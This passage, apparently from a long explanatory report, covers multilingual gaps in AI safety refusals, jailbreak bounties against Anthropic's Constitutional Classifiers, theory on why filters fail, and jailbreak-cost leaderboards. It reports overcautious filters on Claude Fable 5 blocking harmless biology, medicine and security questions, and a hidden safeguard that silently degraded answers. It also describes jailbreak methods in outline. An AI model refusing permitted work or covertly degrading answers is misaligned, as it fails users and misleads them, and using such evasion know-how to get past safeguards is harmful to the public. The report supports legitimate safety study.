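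These scores also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the model rarely refused. But the harmful prompts scored lower on average than their high-resource counterparts, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model refuses. Refusals increased when the researchers added the harmfulness direction to the activations, though low-resource languages needed more of it and the model still answered some prompts.

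The failure resembles that of a filter whose threshold suits English but is too high for Khmer. The researchers used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per target language to calibrate a small classifier that strengthens the harm signal in prompts it labels harmful and removes it from the rest. In the low-resource languages, this widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 points to 54.5. A similar shift in scores might explain why two guards in *SEA-SafeguardBench* did best with a threshold near 0.1.

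This result makes the mismatched generalization explanation more specific. In these models, the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones had largely carried over to rare languages, but the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it had not.

### Guard models outside English

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages, with about 1,000 prompts in each. Grok 3, an AI model, wrote the prompts in English around local scenarios, with half meant to be safe and half unsafe. Google's translation service translated them, native speakers corrected the translations, and three native speakers labelled each prompt.

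Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1 or less in the African languages. Random guessing would score about 50, since the set is balanced. The guards that were better at recognising unsafe prompts often had larger drops in performance from English to the African languages, much as the best guards in Young's study dropped the most on new prompts. General-purpose language models classified the prompts better than the specialised guards. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another African-language benchmark, every family of models also scored highest in English, where one guard reached 97.

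Training can remove much of this gap. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports results for separate guards in English and ten South Asian languages, each trained on data in its own language. Accuracy on users' prompts ranged only from 83.6% in Tamil to 86.4% in English, and on models' replies from 81.2% in Gujarati to 84.9% in English. These languages have far less text online than English, so a shortage of safety examples may matter more for a guard than a shortage of general text. These guards could still do worse on prompts from another source, as Young's results suggest.

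### Translation

All of these comparisons assume that translation preserves the request, but translation errors can make the failure rate look too high or too low. If a bad translation hides the harm, the model is right to answer, but the tester wrongly records a failure. If the translation drops the slang or local references that make a request dangerous, the test may be easier for the model than real use.

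The first kind of error matters in Gaikwad's own small test of Llama 3.1 8B because the test used only machine translation. The model gave unsafe replies to none of the 75 harmful prompts in English, but to 35 of their 375 translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad checked part of the translation problem by keeping only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, and the rates changed by at most 2.4 percentage points. Because the 375 prompts are five translations of the same 75, they are weaker evidence than 375 independent prompts would be.

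Even a perfectly translated prompt can test something different from the original. In the joint test, the Canadian team pointed out that a prompt about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, which differs substantially from the Farsi people use in chats.

Translated benchmarks also keep the labeling errors of the original. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the multilingual benchmark PolyGuardPrompts consists of translations from WildGuardMix, and that new annotators often disagreed with WildGuardMix's labels. But these errors affect every language, so they should distort the overall scores more than they distort the differences between languages.

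### Weak ability in the language

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini refused 47% of harmful prompts in English but 1% in Yoruba. Three of the six models tested refused none of the Yoruba prompts. Their replies were not necessarily all harmful, since a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. Human annotators scored harm, helpfulness and comprehension separately from refusal.

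Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their command of the language was too poor, not because they refused. In the joint test, gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. One of the two models answered half of the Cantonese prompts in English and most of the rest in Mandarin. One French reply passed as acceptable because the model had misunderstood the instruction.

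A model that is weak in a language can also appear safer in that language than in English. Gaikwad left out 25 prompts about copyrighted text because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. Including those prompts would have made the model look safer in Yoruba for reasons unrelated to safety training.

Low refusal rates overstate the danger from models that write a language badly, because their harmful answers are less useful. As models get better at the language, this protection disappears and any gap in refusals matters more.

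### Judges that fail in the same languages

In the joint test, the automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of Japanese replies, 15.0% of Telugu replies and 10.6% of Mandarin replies. These errors are as large as the gaps between languages that the test was meant to measure. Scarce training data doesn't fully explain them, since the disagreement in Kiswahili was at most 5%. The judge's most common error was accepting replies that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help, so the test undercounts harmful replies. In Farsi, the judge also overlooked refusals that didn't come at the start of a reply, which makes a model look less cautious than it is.

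LLM judges are also weak in some languages on other tasks. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews evidence that they agree with people less when they score answers one at a time than when they compare two, with particularly low agreement in Bengali and Odia. Safety testers normally need answers scored one at a time. Adding more judges may not help, because different models disagree substantially about safety across languages (*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, 2026). People can agree more closely. In the Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin study, annotators disagreed about harm in fewer than 5% of cases, and their agreement did not consistently drop from English to the other two languages.

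This problem is serious for Gaikwad's result. The judge was Llama-Guard-3-1B, which did not pass about a third of the harmless prompts in Young's test. If it wrongly flags 9% of replies in the five other languages and almost none in English, those errors alone could account for the whole difference. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody has checked the judge's verdicts in this test.

The main result from Aziz and colleagues is much more secure. Human reviewers agreed with 92.5% of the 600 judge verdicts they checked, and the refusal gap between the top and bottom tiers is 44 percentage points. The judge also mistook answers for refusals more often than the reverse, so the true refusal rates are probably lower than reported.

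### Recent frontier models

Most of the evidence on low-resource languages comes from small or older open models. *CultureGuard* (2025) found that most open models were less safe outside English but that larger ones generally did better, which suggests that the gap might close in the strongest systems.

The February 2026 system card (a report on pre-release tests) for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 gives results by language. Anthropic ran about 6,000 handwritten prompts, some harmful and some harmless, in each of seven languages. The miss rates below are the shares of harmful prompts that did not get a harmless reply.

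| Language | Misses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Misses, Claude Opus 4.6 | False alarms, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.40% | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| French | 1.54% | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Russian | 1.96% | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.66% | 0.36% | 0.56% |
| Arabic | 1.81% | 0.13% | 1.09% |
| Hindi | 2.08% | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Korean | 2.91% | 0.28% | 0.82% |

Sonnet 4.5 failed to refuse harmful requests least often in English and about twice as often in Korean. The later Opus 4.6 failed most often in English, so the other six languages tested no longer have a higher failure rate than English. Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests two to three times as often in Arabic, Hindi and Korean as in English, so the remaining difference is mostly extra caution.

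None of the seven languages is in the low-resource tier that Aziz and colleagues used, where refusals in open models collapsed. Recent Claude models can be useful in that tier. The four models listed on Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page score between 87.0% and 98.5% in Yoruba, and between 94.0% and 99.2% in Swahili, on a scale where English is 100%. If these models failed to refuse, poor language skills would hardly limit the harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still warned in July 2026 that safety training can degrade in lower-resource languages (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*).

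Anthropic's newer figures, in the September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, cover the same seven languages but pool them, so they are less informative about differences between languages. The model missed 5.3% of harmful requests without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and 0.5% on Anthropic's chat site, which has one. Its false alarm rates were 0% and 0.34%, respectively. If each language had the same number of prompts, the 5.3% could come from the same miss rate in every language, or from 4% in six languages and 13% in the seventh.

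The safety institutes have not filled this gap. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that their next joint exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents in English and eight other languages and used two automated judges instead of one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) had found no later exercise as of November 2026.

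## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers under paid attack

Most of the tests described so far used prompts that researchers had fixed in advance. Anthropic has paid outsiders to search for failures in one of its filters, Constitutional Classifiers, which is meant to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It has published how many queries they sent and how often they succeeded.

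The paid attackers were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur can't check the answers, so a strategy that works reliably is far more dangerous than one that works only once.

### Training data from written rules

Developers have few real requests for help with such weapons, so they train the filter on invented ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to block and what to allow. The chemistry rules, for instance, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring restricted ones. A model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each rule. Software then produced more examples by translating these, rewording them and combining them with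 known jailbreak techniques. The researchers trained two classifiers on the examples, one to check users' requests and one to check the protected model's answers.

This method deliberately includes many rare kinds of request in the training data, but the filter also has to handle techniques its developers didn't think of. The researchers tested an improved version on attacks built from techniques they had left out of the training data. According to Anthropic, the classifiers cut the success rate of such attacks from 86% to 4.4%. No single technique got answers to all ten test questions. Still, at a 4.4% success rate, someone who made 20 attempts would have about a 60% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

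The answer classifier produces a new score after every token, and the software stops the answer as soon as a score passes the threshold. Whether an answer gets through therefore depends on its highest score,

max σ(z_t) over all tokens t,

where z_t is the classifier's logit after token t and σ is the sigmoid function. A long harmless answer has more chances of a stray high score than a short one.

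Sharma and colleagues first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a prototype. About 183 people actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, though nine contained such answers to more than six. One report seemed to show a complete success, but only because a software error had let some text through after the filter flagged it.

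The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, so its resistance to attack was weak evidence that a usable filter would hold up. The improved version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers tested this version only with automated attacks, but in May Anthropic (2025) announced a new invitation-only bounty programme to test the classifiers on its model Claude Opus 4.

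### A cheap probe and a second classifier

The original classifiers judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this, so the team built an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. It used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they looked for ways to reduce this.

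They set the thresholds of these classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues had accepted up to 0.5% extra refusals on WildChat's longer conversations and 5% on single requests. Only one conversation in a thousand scores above a 0.1% threshold, so very few conversations determine where it falls. In a sample of 10,000, about ten would score above it, and chance would typically shift the true refusal rate by about a third. Any harmful conversations in WildChat would push the threshold up. Like every threshold calibrated on harmless text, this one doesn't limit how many harmful conversations the classifiers miss.

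The final system saves money by starting with a very cheap test. As the guarded model writes, it produces activations, the internal numbers from which it computes each token. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights, adds them up and converts the sum to a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. The system averages the probe's output over neighbouring tokens, which keeps a single stray value from blocking an answer.

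When the probe's score passes a threshold, the software sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. On past attacks, the scores of the probe and an ordinary classifier were less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, which probably explains why the combination did better than either alone.

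The cascade blocks an exchange only if the probe escalates it and the combined score also flags it, so a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it, whereas a harmful answer had to get past both of the layers described at the start. If the probe caught 99% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 98% of those, the system would catch about 97%. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, and most of what it escalates will be harmless.

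In December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic. The full system would have refused 0.05% of the traffic, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. Some of those refused exchanges may have been harmful, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of the traffic.

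Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the original two-classifier design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so most of the drop didn't depend on the new architecture. The saving in computation is clearer, since Anthropic puts the overhead at about 1%. The refusal rate for specialists can also be higher than the average over all traffic. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in refusals on chemistry questions, and the filters on Claude Fable 5, a later model, raise the same problem.

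### What the vulnerability counts support

Cunningham and colleagues report bounty campaigns against four versions of the system. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the harmful detail an unguarded model gives. The intervals below are exact 95% Poisson intervals calculated from their counts, and assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate.

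| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010–0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001–0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade without probe | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003–0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001–0.028 | 0.050% |

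The observed rate fell almost fourfold, from one vulnerability per 53,000 queries in the first system to one per 198,000 in the last, but the last figure is based on a single vulnerability. Its interval runs from about one in 8 million queries to one in 36,000 and covers most of the first system's interval.

The final system received 22% of the two systems' combined queries, so if both were equally robust, each of the 14 vulnerabilities had a 22% chance of being found there. The chance that at most one would be found there is about 15% (a one-sided p-value of 0.15), which is too high to rule out luck. If the final system's 198,000 queries had revealed no vulnerabilities, p would have been about 0.04, which is still only moderately strong evidence that it was more robust.

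There is slightly better evidence that exchange classifiers as a group beat the original design. Together, the three later systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which gives a one-sided p of about 0.045 when compared with the original. But nobody planned this comparison in advance, and the campaigns differed in other ways.

For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with scoring guides. It also stopped deducting queries from participants' credits. That change encourages people to send more queries, which lowers the number of vulnerabilities found per query even if the filter is no better, while bigger rewards and more information should raise it. The last two systems make the fairest comparison because Anthropic tested them under similar rules. At the cascade's rate, participants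 would have found 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in the final system's 198,000 queries, and they found one.

The assumption of independence is also wrong. An attacker sends many variations of one idea, learns from each refusal and may turn one success into several. The 695,000 queries against the first system therefore amount to far fewer independent attempts, and its 13 vulnerabilities may come from a few underlying ideas. If they came from only five ideas, the p-value for the difference between the first and last systems would be about 0.6. The correct intervals are wider than those in the table, but how much wider can't be calculated from the published counts.

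Such counts can miss universal jailbreaks, and the campaigns provide one direct example. In the bounty programme's campaign of 569,000 queries against the two-stage cascade, no attack got answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. An earlier abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on the website of the machine learning conference ICLR, presented this cascade as the new production system and cited that result as evidence of protection against universal jailbreaks. A footnote in the later paper adds that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

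When Anthropic announced the final system, it wrote that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it. The bounty results alone had supported nearly the same claim about the cascade. The final system received only about a third as many queries as the cascade, although participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on them.

### Random errors and the nearest error

A low miss rate limits an attacker who guesses blindly, but one who learns from each attempt may need far fewer tries. Suppose an attack depends on 20 yes-or-no choices and only one combination works. Random guesses would succeed about once in a million tries. If every reply revealed whether the last change had helped, an attacker could settle the choices one by one in about 20 tries. Real filters usually reveal some information, though much less than this.

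In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) studied a geometric version of this problem in image classifiers. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image could make a good classifier fail, which had surprised researchers. Ford and colleagues argued that the classifiers' errors on randomly distorted images already implied such failures.

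An image is a list of d numbers, which makes it a point in d-dimensional space. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to each number. Suppose a flat boundary separates correct from incorrect classifications, and the original image is correctly classified at distance D from it. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error. This component is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

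D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With an error rate of one in a million, the nearest error is 4.75 standard deviations from the original image. A typical noisy image is much farther away, at about σ√d, because each of the noise's d components has an average square of σ². In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, d is 3,072, so that distance is about 55 standard deviations.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to nearest error | Typical noisy CIFAR-10 image |
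|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 24 times farther |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 15 times farther |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 12 times farther |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 9 times farther |

Making random errors ten million times rarer increases the distance to the nearest error only from 2.33σ to 6.00σ. Almost all the noise points in directions that don't affect the classification, whereas someone searching for an error can move straight toward the boundary. The searcher's advantage grows with the number of dimensions. For an image with 150,000 numbers and an error rate of one in a million, a typical noisy copy is about 80 times farther from the original than the nearest error is.

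Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the nearest errors they could find in several image classifiers. Most distances were close to the predictions. In one example, 0.1% of noisy copies of a photograph were misclassified as a particular breed of dog. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be 0.246 from the photograph, and a search found one at 0.189. A typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. A search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

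The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if noisy images have an error rate μ below one half, at least half of them lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the set of errors has. At a given error rate, a flat boundary makes the median distance to the nearest error as large as possible, so curving the boundary can't increase it. The theorem applies to images that already contain noise, so it doesn't guarantee an error near the clean original.

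Errors found by deliberate search may also differ from those found by random testing. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, trained networks on an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary test errors tended to lie near that boundary, on images that people would also find difficult. Deliberate searches found errors almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. Restricting the search to realistic images eliminated 90% of these errors. A tester who collects random failures may therefore learn little about the failures an attacker will find, unless the attacker is forced to use realistic inputs.

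### What changes when the input is text

The figure of 4.75 standard deviations has no direct counterpart for text. Text consists of separate tokens, so nobody can add a little Gaussian noise to a sentence, and there is no standard measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. Ford and colleagues also assume that a small change does not affect the correct label. But changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and the filter is then right to let it through.

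Their search used the network's gradients, which show how each small change to the input affects the output. People who attack a hosted filter can't see its gradients and may learn only whether it blocked their input. They can also send far fewer queries than they could run on their own computer, and the provider may notice the attempts.

To be useful, an attack on a filter must also leave the guarded model able to help. Cunningham and colleagues tested two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. An attacker without expertise would have trouble telling the right answers from the wrong ones. This protection could shrink as models improve, and some attacks already reduce accuracy less than others.

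Despite these differences, an attacker who searches for failures is still a problem. For text, no formula relates the miss rate on random requests to the effort needed to find a request that gets through, so the only way to measure that effort is to search.

### Computational limits on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the best filters of certain kinds can't reliably protect some models. Its main theorem covers filters that check prompts, run much faster than the model they guard and have no access to its internals. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, someone could build a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones.

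The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The standard puzzle asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large secret primes. Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes has to square r about t times in sequence, and that extra computers can't speed this up. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

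In the proof, the puzzle's solution is the key to an encrypted harmful request. The encrypted text looks random, and the construction hides it in the random choices that produce an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out, but the faster filter does not, so it can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. These harmful prompts look statistically typical to every fast filter and are not in the input tail, so training on more rare requests would not help.

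The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which is widely believed but unproved. More importantly, the model must be built to decrypt and obey hidden requests, which ordinary language models don't do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when an attacker stole over $60 million from a program on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by exploiting a weakness that had seemed theoretical.

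Two related theorems apply to filters with more computing time, including filters slower than the model, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker through a cryptographic key. Another theorem shows that filters on answers can also fail. Its proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm so that checking whether an answer is harmful is too hard for the filter. This could matter for a complicated plan whose consequences nobody can foresee, but it is less relevant to answers that an expert would immediately recognise as weapon instructions.

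The main theorem only partly applies to Anthropic's final system. The system's second classifier is smaller than the strongest models it might guard, as the theorem assumes, but it reads answers as well as requests. The probe also uses the guarded model's internal activations. A model that decrypted a hidden request would have to represent it internally, where a probe might detect it. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters without access to a model's internals. Their result rules out a general guarantee for such filters, but it doesn't show that any particular deployed filter will fail.

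### What it costs to break a model

Defenders can grant all of this and still argue that a filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, as long as breaking it takes more time, money or skill than most attackers have. Testers have long rated safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand someone with tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an announcement by the nonprofit FAR.AI, assumes that every leading model can be broken at some price and focuses on how high that price is.

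Sharma and colleagues give a reason why an imperfect filter might still be worth having. They imagine a weapon project as a series of steps and assume a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. If ten steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is 0.6%. However, the steps would probably not be independent, because an attack that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. If success on one step guaranteed success on the rest, the chance would stay at 60%, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the attacker has a universal jailbreak.

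Participants in Anthropic's campaign spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, or about ten months of full-time work, and found one vulnerability. With only one success, the average time per vulnerability is very uncertain (95% interval: about 310 to 69,000 hours). The successful attack took only 30 hours to develop. An attacker who starts with the right idea needs much less time than the average, and anyone who receives a finished jailbreak needs almost none.

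*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) compared the cost of breaking four leading models in July 2026. The researchers collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, which can form more than 100 million combinations, and tested 1,000 random combinations on each model. An experienced red-teamer chose another 500. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any of five domains. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and continued only with the promising ones.

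Of the random combinations, 63 were universal against SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. None was universal against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The next table shows the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by drawing random combinations and screening them this way.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
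|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The dollar amounts depend heavily on the method. FAR.AI's announcement gives $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, while the table gives $206. The lower figure appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. For an attacker who skips the screening step, the estimate rises to $954. These figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried, so it is more trustworthy than any single dollar estimate.

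The $14,200 figure has a different basis. It comes from the 3/n rule for tests with no successes, which here still allows up to about three universal combinations in 1,000. A random search would therefore need to try at least about 330 combinations on average, at an estimated price of $14,200. This is a lower bound, and a larger test with no successes would raise it without any change in the models. In biology, the bound is the same for Grok and Claude, so it can't show which is better defended.

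Timm and colleagues write that, if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find it. That is too strong, because the calculation puts a minimum on the average cost, and some attackers will succeed for less than the average. If the average is $14,200, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420.

Errors by the automated judge could also hide some successes. In a check against human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful attacks overall and 33% in biology. If it missed a third of a combination's successes, a combination that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. These errors may partly explain why the test found no universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok and Gemini. They can't have made finding one impossible, though, because the same test found ten in biology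 for the older Grok 4.3.

The success rate of random attacks can greatly understate the danger from an expert. The expert's combinations were universal 77% of the time against Grok and 46% against Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% for the random ones. Experience raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. But random and expert attacks tended to succeed in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models, so random tests can apparently still locate weak points fairly well.

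The expert found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT either, which is stronger evidence in their favour than the random test alone. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI for red-teaming earlier versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so the testers had some experience with such defences. But 500 combinations from one person are a small sample of what skilled attackers might try. The leaderboard also measures only whether attacks succeed, so a model's price could be high partly because it refuses many legitimate questions.

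Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to the target's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage cascade used automated tools, and the $14,200 figure doesn't rule out a cheaper search of that kind.

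## False alarms from Claude Fable 5's filters on specialist questions

FAR.AI's testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but their leaderboard didn't count the legitimate requests that the model's filters blocked. Users began complaining about these blocks within a day of the model's release.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to the public with new classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, these cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the user gets a notice and an answer from a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic calls a fallback. According to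 the system card (Anthropic, 2026), developers who use the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback. Anthropic also writes there that it put robustness and coverage first in order to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision later.

Another safeguard originally made Fable 5's answers worse, without notifying users, when it detected work on building frontier AI models. After an outcry, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 too. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can have a narrower target and raise very few false alarms. Attackers can learn from a fallback notice that their last attempt failed, so making blocks visible may reduce precision somewhat.

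### Complaints in the first days

Claburn (2026) collected early reports in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, wrote that the filter treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, found that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 at the start of nearly every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!". Another user couldn't get help editing a security architect's résumé.

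Security staff had similar trouble. *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported a complaint from the researcher Valentina Palmiotti that Fable rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. For Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the journalist asked "What is protein?" and got a downgrade, but the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic can change these filters without changing the model, so tests from different days may have measured different filters.

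Such reports can't provide an error rate, because people whose requests went through had no reason to file a report. But unlike the overall figures, they do suggest who was having trouble.

### What the published rates count

Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session counts if it contains at least one fallback, whether or not the filter was right to flag the request. The average share of sessions with a false alarm is therefore also below 5%, and could be much lower.

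Developments Today's *A powerful model lands with an immediate usability problem*, which retells a Fast Company report, attributes a much smaller figure to Anthropic, saying that fallbacks affect about 0.05% of queries. The launch announcement gives no rate per query. Cunningham and colleagues report the same number, but as the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic that an earlier filter would have refused in December 2025, six months before Fable 5 came out. The press may have taken it from there, though this is only a guess.

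Both rates could be correct, since one session contains many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a fallback, a session would need about 100 queries to have a 5% chance of one. Fallbacks probably cluster in sessions about a single topic, which would raise the number of queries needed. Long coding sessions may have that many queries, but ordinary chats do not. Without a better source for the 0.05%, only the session figure is worth using.

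Goldman (2026) reports a third figure, 0.03% of traffic, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. This figure concerns only the original, hidden form of the safeguard against AI development and provides no information about biologists or security staff.

### How an average hides a concentrated error

An overall false alarm rate is an average of the rates in different groups of users, weighted by how much each group uses the model. Suppose 0.1% of users are biologists, everyone sends the same number of requests, and the filter blocks half of the biologists' requests. This adds

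0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 percentage points, to the overall rate. The model would be close to useless for these biologists, yet the change could disappear in the normal variation from week to week. Likewise, a fallback rate of just under 5% of sessions is compatible with a fallback in every single session of a group that accounts for almost 5% of use.

Sampling more traffic at random is an inefficient way to find such a group. A sample of 10,000 requests would include only about ten from the biologists in this example. A developer who wants to know the error rate on biologists' requests has to look for those requests specifically.

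The hidden safeguard had this pattern by design. Claburn quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If all of that traffic came from those organizations and they used the model as much as others did, the safeguard would have affected at least 30% of their requests.

An overall benchmark score can also hide the problem. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI scored the model twice, once counting Opus 4.8's replacement answers and once counting every refusal as a failure. The overall Vals Index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, and the model's rank fell from second to 94th. The difference between the two GPQA scores is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 got right after a filter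 had stopped Fable 5 from answering, so the filters must have intervened on at least 37.6% of the questions.

### An anonymous test with exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* measured false alarms on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. The same setup with Opus 4.8 as a control produced no blocks. The write-up names no author or institution, but it describes the method in enough detail for others to repeat it.

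| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| Virology | 11 |
| High-school biology | 15 |

The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. That rate depends on which subjects the tester chose, and it would have been lower with more mathematics questions. Rates in professional evaluations also varied with the choice of tasks. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, while the model refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents.

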